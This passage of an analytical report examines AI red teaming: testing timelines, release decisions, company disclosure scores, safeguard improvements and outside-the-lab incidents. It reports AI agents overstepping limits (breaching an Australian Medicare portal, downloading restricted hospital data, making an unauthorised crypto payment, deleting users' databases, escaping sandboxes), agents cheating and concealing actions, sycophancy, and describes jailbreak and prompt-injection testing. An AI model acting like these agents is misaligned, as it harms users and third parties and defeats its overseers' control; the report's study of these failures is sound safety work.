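Restricting access also has limits. Just Security argues that it only gains time, and reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access through one of Anthropic's vendors. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with added safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The April decision to restrict access therefore gave defenders and Anthropic's engineers about two months to prepare.

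### Reports of shorter testing

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter said that testers had recently had only days to assess new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One person who knew about the testing of o3, OpenAI's next model, said that testing had been more thorough when the technology was "less important", as quoted by Windows Central.

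Those sources were anonymous, but METR, an outside organization that tested o3, said publicly that it had "relatively little time". TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* adds that METR had more time with the earlier model o1.

That spring, OpenAI said publicly that it had "extensive evaluation and testing in place before launch" for the frontier risks it knew of. This is compatible with the reports, because a company that has automated its tests can run a long list of them in a few days. Comparing six months with a few days also exaggerates the change, since developers can now reuse tests they had to invent for GPT-4. But automation helps less with open-ended work, in which experts need time to learn how an unfamiliar model behaves.

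The problem extends beyond OpenAI, as the hurried outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. Anthropic also acknowledges that an outside evaluation of Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research was "severely time constrained" and that the results should be treated as a minimum estimate of that ability. A hurried test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to find one that isn't there, so its errors tend to favour release.

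### Who decides under the safety frameworks

The Future of Life Institute compared how developers' safety frameworks assigned the release decision in late 2025.

| Developer | Who decides | Who can check or reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse it |
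| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, which approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | One of those councils periodically reviews how the framework is working |
| Meta | A leadership team whose members are not specified | Nobody named |
| xAI | Not defined | Nobody named |

The institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. None of the five frameworks in the table gives outside testers a vote on release. OpenAI's advisers can recommend against a release, but its leaders can reject the advice. xAI links release to benchmark thresholds, but these are closer to guidelines because its framework allows that the benefits of a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

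Anyone who sees the test score can check whether a company kept to a fixed threshold. But the threshold's usefulness depends on the quality of the test. Mythos Preview achieved top scores on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so those tests could reveal little about how much further its abilities went. Anthropic had to rely more on trends and on reports from its own staff. It concluded that the model could not yet dramatically speed up AI research, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

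Anthropic had already moved away from strict thresholds in February 2026. Earlier versions of its framework tied each threshold to required protections. The third version still requires the company to say which thresholds a model has crossed, but puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. The Mythos Preview decision shows why judgment is useful, since executives acted on a danger that the rules did not cover. The same freedom would let less cautious executives release a model that a strict rule would have stopped. The EU's Code leaves developers this freedom, because Measure 4.2 lets them proceed once they have judged the risks acceptable.

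### Should testers have a veto?

The GPT-4o case is a good argument for letting testers stop a launch. Its testers had noticed that something was wrong, and OpenAI would have lost little by waiting because the old version still worked. A veto would also have protected the Chinese testers whose managers told them to stop. Staff may know about dangers that executives have commercial reasons to discount. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who believe AI's power is dangerously outpacing human control over it.

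The main argument against giving red teams a veto over releases is that skilled teams nearly always find something. UK AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, so a veto triggered by any successful attack could block every release. Testers also concentrate on harm, while somebody has to consider benefits, such as the help Mythos Preview gave defenders in fixing flaws. A veto could also make testing worse, because companies choose most of their testers and would have a stronger reason to choose lenient ones, and engineers might share less with a team that could cancel their launch.

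The Fable 5 dispute shows the risk of stopping a model before there is an agreed way to rate a finding. The government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If the finding was as minor as Anthropic and Moussouris believed, customers went almost three weeks without the models for little benefit.

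A temporary veto would avoid some of these problems. The head of testing could delay a launch for, say, two weeks, and only a board committee could end the delay early, by answering the objection in writing. With GPT-4o, two weeks might have been enough for someone to work out what felt wrong and write a test for it. Executives could still release the model afterwards, but a regulator could read the objection and the answer. Without protection from dismissal by the people whose launch was at stake, the head of testing would probably not use the veto.

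## What companies promised and what they can be shown to have done

Most of what outsiders know about a company's red teaming comes from the company itself. Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies promised the White House that they would red team their most powerful models, involve outside experts and publish the results. By the end of 2024, only two had published enough to show that their red teaming covered every risk in the pledge.

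### Scoring the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each. It uses only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, found by hand and with an AI search tool. A company earns a point only if its documents show that it kept that part of the promise.

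Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest. Two people awarding points at random to about half the indicators would agree half the time. Corrected for chance, the researchers' agreement was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the pledges.

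The companies averaged 53% overall but 35% on red teaming. Seven had shown that their own staff red teamed for misuse, social harms and national security risks, and eight that outsiders took part. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they covered every promised risk. Amazon and Meta did not get credit for this because the researchers found no evidence that they had tested whether their models could copy themselves, or what the models might do with tools.

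The 53% is slightly inflated. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically received the points for watermarking. Palantir, which the researchers do not consider a frontier developer, automatically received the points for protecting a model's parameters from theft. Without these automatic points, the companies earned just under half of the available points. Palantir's points also explain why the paper gives two averages for protecting parameters, 17% and 23%. The automatic points do not affect the red-teaming scores.

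Some of the credit for outside red teaming was generous. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned it only by taking part in the DEF CON contest of August 2023. The pledge was to involve independent experts in every major release within its scope, so taking part in a single public event is weak evidence of keeping it. The contest's participants attacked language models, while Stability AI's flagship at the end of 2024 was an image generator. Without these four points, the red-teaming average would fall to 27%.

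Other scores look harsh. Salesforce said it had run 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises, but scored zero because it did not explain what the internal ones covered or how it organised the external ones. IBM scored zero on red teaming, yet earned a separate point for publishing red-teaming results. The researchers found "no relevant evidence" of outside red teaming at Amazon, although they noted elsewhere that Amazon had reported using it.

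A zero therefore means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public proof, not that the company did no testing. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish proof. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied, and the magazine found that companies had made some progress on red teaming.

Failing to publish test results is harder to excuse, because the companies had promised to publish them. Only Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI earned the point for doing so. Google and Amazon described kinds of testing but did not give the results. This comes close to a broken promise, but the pledge applied only to models above a certain level of capability, and some of the flagship models the researchers scored may have fallen below it.

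### Red teaming in the safety frameworks

Many developers have since made more detailed promises in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 of these documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for Anthropic's framework.

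The companies did worst on open-ended red teaming, which looks for dangers that nobody has listed yet. All 12 scored between 0 and 10%. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company committed to a process for finding them. All 12 also scored 10% or less on using red-team findings to revise their account of how a model could cause harm. The EU's Code of Practice requires some open-ended testing, so a company that signed it may have to do more than it promised in its own framework.

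Stelling and colleagues rated only what companies promised to do. They gave no credit for past work that a framework does not promise to continue, such as the open-ended red teaming Anthropic described in 2022. Their standard was also demanding, since it drew on methods that airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write G42's framework, which came third. They disclose this and publish the reasons for every score.

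Much of the industry could score higher by copying practices that some companies already use. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. But copying would hardly help with open-ended red teaming, because no framework contains a good example.

### What developers disclosed about five models

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers on evidence up to 3 June. Its overall grades are a poor guide to red teaming because they also reflect matters such as military contracts and whether a company endorsed a statement against building superintelligence. The evidence behind the grades is more useful, and comes from system cards, other public documents and survey answers from five of the companies.

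| Model | Named outside testers | Longest outside test | Deepest access reported | One reported result | One gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Not stated | Unreleased versions, with the model's full written reasoning | The model did about five hours' worth of expert work in a simulated network attack that takes over ten | No uplift study |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular | Two to three weeks | A version without trained refusals or filters | Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk from scheming than in earlier models | No reported tests of manipulation |
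| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Two to three weeks | The model with its safety filters off | Hacking ability reached Google's alert threshold but not its critical level | Google left out two of seven AI research tasks because they needed internet access |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research and SecureBio | Not stated | A version without trained refusals or filters | Without safeguards, the model met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons | No reported tests of manipulation |
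| Z.ai's GLM-5 | None | None | None | The model scored 43.2% on a benchmark for finding software flaws | No details of any tests for dangerous abilities |

The Western companies in the table disclosed much more than Z.ai, the only Chinese developer listed. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. It reported the benchmark score as a sign of the model's ability, not as part of a risk assessment. Chinese developers have to satisfy their government's security assessment, so Z.ai may have done tests it did not publish. The institute found no public mention of outside testing at two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, or at France's Mistral.

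The American company xAI also disclosed little. The system card for its Grok 4.1 model names no outside testers. It does report that the model did worse than before on tests of manipulation and deception. However, xAI did not assign the model a risk level under its own framework, so readers cannot tell how serious the company considered the result.

Google has become more open about who tests its models. A year earlier, the institute could not name the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro had at most three weeks, compared with three to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's testers had two to three weeks, the same as for GPT-5. Both companies still gave testers less than the four weeks that the EU Code uses as an example.

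If a model could misuse its access to a company's systems, tests that finish after staff have started using it come too late to prevent the first harm. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after its staff had been using the model widely, while Meta said that outside testing of Muse Spark came first. Anthropic and Google did not say which came first.

None of the nine developers reported an uplift study for its model in the comparison, although Anthropic had run one for the previous version, Opus 4.6. The Future of Life Institute also found no mention of an independent expert checking any of the companies' own safety tests.

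The public learns least about whether companies fix the faults that testers find. The institute asked who the outside testers were, what access they had and whether they could publish, but its measure of outside testing does not cover fixes. Meta came closest to addressing this when it rated Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk as "high" without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. But this is Meta's assessment of its own safeguards, and the ratings do not show which faults testers found, which of them Meta fixed, or whether anyone repeated the attacks afterwards.

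### Reports that came late or never

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that a draft of the framework set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for hacking, and the final version of the framework, from August, no longer contained them. The change left outsiders without a fixed standard for judging the model, though it does not prove that xAI removed the limits because of Grok 4.

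Six of the companies that promised a framework at the Seoul summit had not published one when the researchers checked: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba had none either, but they had not signed the Seoul pledge. A count of broken promises would therefore make DeepSeek look better than xAI, even though xAI has published more about its testing.

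Companies can also make their promises easier to keep by changing them. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. A company scored against its latest promises could appear to improve even if its testing had stayed the same.

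Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report no later than a new model's release. A launch without one, like Grok 4's, could now lead to a penalty if the model were large enough for the law to apply.

### Reasons for silence

Some details, such as a working jailbreak, the exact questions in a biological weapons test or the settings of a safety filter, could help attackers, and this is the best reason to withhold them. It does not justify hiding how many people tested the model or for how long. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about disclosing how companies protect a model's parameters. They accept that complete openness could weaken security, but point out that at least one company had published something on each of their security indicators, so the others could probably say more.

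OpenAI says some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, including the American and British government institutes for some of their tests. A company may also lack the right to publish what it has learned from a government or a competitor.

Companies' bug bounties differ in how much they let participants disclose. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on all five of its biology questions for GPT-5.5. Both required participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI's covered every prompt, reply and finding. OpenAI could still report how many people had found a jailbreak without revealing their methods. Google lets researchers decide when to publish, although it expects advance notice and may withhold the reward if they put users in danger.

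Companies also have legal reasons to stay vague, since a precise promise can lead to a penalty under SB 53 and a published finding can become evidence in a lawsuit. Stelling and colleagues reply that this legal exposure makes a framework useful for accountability. They are right about a framework's purpose, but while the promises remain voluntary, the most open companies take the most legal risk. A law requiring every developer to disclose the same facts would reduce this disadvantage.

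Concern about reputation can similarly discourage openness. A developer that reports 200 faults may look more careless than one that reports five, even if it found more only because it searched harder. Public rankings partly correct for this by rewarding disclosure. But they also give companies a reason to write better reports without doing better tests, because the people who compile the rankings mostly cannot see the tests.

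Smaller developers may score lower because they have fewer people to run tests and write up the results. In the 2024 scores, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. But a lack of resources cannot be the whole explanation, because Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last with 13%. Apple had signed the pledge only five months before the cut-off, which may partly explain its low score.

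Developers could publish many facts about an exercise at little risk: who the outside testers were, if they agree to be named, how long they had, which version they attacked, who paid them, and whether they finished before staff began using the model. For each of these, at least one developer in the table has already given an answer. The number of serious faults, and how many the company has fixed, is more sensitive because it shows what the company knew. The risk is mainly legal, since an attacker can't learn what to type from a number.

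From January 2028, Illinois will have a partial check on what companies leave out. The outside auditors its law requires must receive unredacted copies of everything a large developer publishes under the act, so they could see whether a deleted passage contained a dangerous technique or only an embarrassing result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's full report, the developer must publish a redacted copy of it and a summary of the audit.

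A disclosure could be very short and still tell customers and regulators a lot. A developer might write that 12 outside testers spent 20 working days attacking the release version in English and Hindi, and reported 40 serious faults. It might add that it fixed 31 of them, confirmed the fixes by repeating the attacks, and released the model with nine faults still open and the voice feature untested. Disclosing that nobody had tested the voice feature might attract attackers, which would give the developer a good reason to test it before launch.

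## Whether red teaming has made deployed systems safer

Red teaming reduces harm only if testers find a flaw, the developer fixes it, and the repaired system withstands attacks that nobody has tried before, including some that would otherwise have hurt somebody. Plenty of evidence shows that testers find flaws, and good evidence from a few cases shows that developers fix them. Some systems have also become much harder to jailbreak, but nobody has yet shown that fewer people come to harm as a result.

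### Flaws found and fixed

The most detailed accounts of testing and repair date from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with CAISI and UK AISI.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two new security flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless, but then found a way past those defences that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

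OpenAI had also tested the product, so this is strong evidence that outsiders can find what a well-resourced company has missed. Persistence mattered too, because a team that stopped at its first assessment would have reported two harmless bugs. The 50% figure measures how often the finished attack worked, not how many customers were at risk.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May 2025, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. The two teams met roughly once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI repaired parts of the product, changed how it enforced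 its policies and retrained some of its classifiers. It also tested its monitoring system against jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, so it retested at least some of the fixes.

UK AISI judged that the full system was "substantially strengthened" over those months. By the end, its experts needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they triggered many warnings while looking for one. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the test, and an ordinary attacker who triggered that many warnings would probably have been banned. But OpenAI gives no figures for how much effort an attack took before and after the repairs.

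Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes five kinds of weakness that government testers found in its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks. The testers tested several versions of the filters, with models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found flaws before and after release. Anthropic patched some flaws and improved its detection of others. One universal jailbreak led the company to redesign the safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. The redesign was probably the most valuable result, because a redesign can also stop related attacks that the testers never tried. Anthropic does not report how many flaws the testers found, how often their attacks worked or how long the repairs took.

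NIST (2025) called these changes "concrete security improvements made as a result of" CAISI's work. CAISI is part of NIST, and NIST referred readers to the companies' own accounts, so its statement adds little independent confirmation. The companies and the agencies benefit from showing that their arrangement works, and the companies chose which examples to publish. The examples show that developers can fix problems that red teams find, but they don't show how often developers do so.

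Measuring how often developers fix reported flaws would require a list of every flaw reported to a developer in a year and the date of each repair. Feffer and colleagues found that most of the flaws behind older jailbreaks reported by outside researchers stayed open. Closer contact with developers may explain part of why flaws found by government testers have been fixed more often. Those testers spoke to OpenAI's engineers about once a week and to Anthropic's every day during critical phases, while researchers without an invitation send a report and wait for a response.

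### Resistance to new attacks

Fixing a jailbreak achieves little if an attacker can quickly find another one. AISI timed its experts as they tried to get around the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed about ten minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long.

This is probably the best published evidence that safeguards have become stronger, but the two attack times are not directly comparable. The expert defeated the first system with a jailbreak that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent developing it. For the second system, the expert had to develop a new one. Attackers can use public jailbreaks too, so the newer system was harder to break as long as no jailbreak for it was public. The comparison also covers only two systems, and the expert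 defeated both. Answers obtained with the jailbreaks AISI has found are nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

AISI credits the progress to several changes that companies made at around the same time: better training in when to refuse, real-time monitoring, and more work on finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. Red teaming is directly responsible only for finding the jailbreaks, although developers also use it to test the refusal training and the monitoring.

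AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI analysed attacks from a large public contest, the Agent Security Challenge, and AISI used them to check whether more capable models are harder to attack. Differences in models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how often a selection of the attacks worked (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into building, testing and deploying them. This makes it more plausible that red teaming helped, but the analysis does not separate red teaming from the rest of that effort.

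Bug bounties could provide similar evidence. Anthropic finds that they bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle flaws. But an unclaimed reward suggests that a system is hard to break only if many skilled people tried to claim it, so a developer would have to publish the number of participants and the hours they spent, as well as the number of rewards paid.

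The gains are also uneven. AISI found that some recent systems could still be jailbroken with basic methods that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours. The same model could be much easier to jailbreak for other harmful requests than for biological ones. A monitor trained to detect questions about viruses does not detect fraud, and a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block. Even within one kind of misuse, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

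Progress has been slowest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can easily remove the model's trained refusals and turn off any filters, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. A red team can therefore improve an open model only before its release. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this worked for open models of proteins, but that further training might undo the protection.

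Open models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even perfect safeguards on a closed model might therefore delay a criminal by only a few months, although defenders can use that time to fix their software.

Meanwhile, attack methods have improved. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the seven hours of expert work may no longer be a good guide to how long an attack takes. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, may never be fully solved. It was already using automated red teaming against the problem, according to *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security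 Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents.

An agent can also misbehave when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's largest reported improvement was in this kind of misbehaviour, with sandbox breaches falling from 39% of scenarios with Mythos 5 to 3.1% with Mythos 5.2. Even if none of that drop came from the newer model recognising a test, the figures do not show which change in training produced it, or whether a red team's findings prompted that change. By contrast, UK AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

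The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers from 30 countries, was similarly mixed in its update on safeguards ahead of the 2026 edition. Developers had made their safeguards harder to bypass, but skilled attackers still often succeeded, and how well the safeguards worked in practice remained uncertain.

### Failures outside the laboratory

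When an AI system harms someone, its developer may never have tested for the failure that caused the harm, may have tested for it and missed it, or may have found it and released the system anyway. Better red teaming would help in the first two cases but not in the third, because the testers had already found the failure.

OpenAI has published more cases of agents misbehaving than any other company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October 2026. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. These cases are weak evidence about released products because many happened before a release. For example, the six cases OpenAI published on 16 September happened during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

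The breach of an Australian Medicare portal is the best known of the 19. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had asked an agent to study public spending on medicine. On 19 June, the agent broke into a government statistics service and retrieved public and non-public data. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that the agent accessed anyone's personal information.

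Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, and staff there first saw the message the next day.

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so red teaming those safeguards, however well, would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI needed to test whether an agent with an innocent task and a live internet connection would stay within its limits, and whether anyone would notice if it did not. OpenAI took almost two months to notice the breach. According to Forlini, it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all activity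 in both.

Supervision failed in similar ways in two other cases. An internal model bypassed the access controls of another government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, and an automated grader marked some of its answers correct. In June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and made an unauthorised payment, which OpenAI discovered in September. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or permitted, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have raised an alarm.

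Government testers have had the same problem. UK AISI gave agents internet access and switched off their safeguards against hacking in the test that led Mythos 5 to attack a real software project. OpenAI reports that UK AISI identified 19 events, separate from OpenAI's own 19 cases. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame for their own incidents on small operational mistakes that let agents get online, and on tasks so hard that the agents tried to cheat, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Estimates of how much harm testing prevents should subtract the harm it causes.

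GPT-5.6 also failed after its release. In July 2026 several software developers reported that it had deleted their files and entire databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The entry also reports that OpenAI had warned about potential risks beforehand, but the summary, which an AI system wrote, is too vague to show whether the warning covered deletions. If it did, OpenAI had found the failure and released the model anyway. Even then, the warning would have protected only customers who read it and kept backups.

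The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a clearer case of a missed failure, since the company had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI was more cautious with a later model built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company first made that model available to a limited group of staff. This limited release served as another round of testing and revealed failures that the pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

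The Grok scandal harmed far more people. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people, for instance to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million, using a broader definition that included men and children. About 23,000 images probably depicted minors, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026).

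A tester without special expertise could have found this problem by uploading a photograph of a consenting adult colleague and asking Grok to undress them. The law prevents testers from trying to generate sexual images of children, but a general block on undressing people in photographs would have protected many of the children too.

Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI had failed to put "appropriate safeguards" in place "from the outset", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. This could mean that xAI never tested for the problem or that it ignored what its testers found. The company acknowledged in a filing that Grok's more permissive modes carried "heightened risks", including non-consensual imagery, but this does not show what it knew before launch.

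xAI restricted the feature only after the public outcry. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that American users could still make such images in the Grok app after the company announced its changes. A short retest would have revealed this as well. More skilled red teamers would have made little difference at xAI unless somebody there was prepared to delay or restrict the feature because of what they found.

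### Why the cause is hard to establish

If a developer's next model causes half as many incidents as the last one, red teaming might be the reason, but there is no untested release of the same model to compare it with. Comparing developers does not solve this problem. xAI discloses little outside testing and had a major scandal, while Anthropic discloses much more and did not have the same one. But Anthropic's main products are not part of a social network where millions of people can share the results, and the two companies also differ in what they choose to allow.

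Developers also add several safeguards at once. Between the two systems that AISI compared, companies had changed their training and monitoring as well as their testing. Even with a detailed record of those changes, researchers might not be able to separate their effects, because developers can use a red team's jailbreaks to train a filter. If the filter then stops an attack, both the red team and the engineers who built the filter contributed.

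Incident counts are a poor measure of harm because they depend on who is looking. OpenAI found many of its cases by searching old records. Outsiders have found more, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's escaped agents had reached more websites than people had believed. Now that OpenAI monitors more of its training and testing, it may report more incidents next year even if its agents behave better.

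Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what an incident report should contain and what records developers should keep for investigators. With such records, an investigator could at least check whether anyone had tested for a failure before it happened.

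METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. In none of the 25 did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is encouraging, but the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it would omit any agent that concealed its actions well.

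The number of users matters too. If a chatbot's incidents double in a year while its conversations triple, the rate of incidents per conversation has fallen by a third, but more people have been harmed. For the worst risks, there may be no incidents to count. Nobody would expect many attacks with AI-designed viruses in any one year, with or without red teaming, so a year without one is very weak evidence that red teaming works.

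### A study that could settle it

The most direct way to measure the effect of red teaming would be to red-team similar products at different times. Suppose 30 companies, including the pharmacy chain from the earlier example, run assistants built on the same language model. None of the assistants has been red-teamed, and there are too few specialists to test them all at once. The organisers could draw lots to decide which to test first.

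| Products | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Waiting | Tested and repaired | Tested and repaired | Tested and repaired |
| 11–20 | Waiting | Waiting | Tested and repaired | Tested and repaired |
| 21–30 | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Tested and repaired |

In February and March, the researchers could compare repaired products with those not yet repaired. An improvement in the underlying model or a new jailbreak spreading online would affect both groups, so it would not distort the comparison much. Nobody would lose protection they already had, and every company would get a red team by April.

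The researchers would need a separate team to attack all 30 products each month with new methods, without knowing which had been repaired. This would show whether the repairs had made the products more resistant in general. The researchers would also need to count harmful failures in real conversations, because a product can become harder for experts to break without becoming any safer for its customers.

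If untested products failed harmfully 20 times in every million conversations and red teaming halved that rate, the researchers would need to count failures in about 2.4 million conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would expect about 47 failures in the untested group and 24 in the red-teamed group. The real number of conversations would be higher because products differ from one another. If failures were a thousand times rarer, each group would need about 2.4 billion conversations. The method could therefore work for more common failures, such as leaked prescriptions or bad medical advice, but not for much rarer ones, such as help with biological weapons.

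People couldn't read millions of conversations, so an AI grader would have to pick out likely failures for them to check. OpenAI already has AI models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood deteriorated, then look for misbehaviour by ChatGPT that might explain it. The organisers would also have to keep repairs from reaching products still waiting for red teaming. If the model's developer used the first red team's findings to retrain the shared model, the waiting products would improve too, and the study would underestimate the benefit of red teaming.

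Frontier models are too few and too different from one another for this kind of trial, but researchers could test red teaming on them by planting flaws. An independent body could hide, say, ten weaknesses in a non-public copy of a model. If a red team found six, the body would know that the team misses a good share of flaws of that kind. It could then give the team's report to the developer and attack the repaired copy with variations on all ten weaknesses. UK AISI has done something related, using an "auditing game" to evaluate ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform.

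Two red teams working separately can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed, without any planted flaws. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team has found half of the flaws the first team found, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss the flaws that are hardest to find.

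Tests with planted flaws or paired teams measure how well red teams find problems and whether repairs hold, but they cannot measure harm to the public. A developer could measure common and less serious harms with little extra work by giving each repair to a random half of its users and comparing complaints and harmful replies between the two halves for a week before giving the repair to everyone.

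## What compulsory red teaming has done in other fields

AI red teaming has too short a record to show whether it prevents harm, but governments have run or required adversarial tests for much longer in nuclear power, banking and aviation security. American nuclear plants have become better at defeating mock attackers. Tests of British banks still find basic weaknesses after a decade, and in 2015 American airport screeners missed nearly everything that undercover testers tried to carry past them.

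### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Since 2005, federal law has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to test the guards at nuclear plants at least once every three years. *Security evaluations*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the tests to include "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock force attacks the plant. The attackers simulate the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the enemy a plant must be able to defeat. It covers the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics, and these details are secret.

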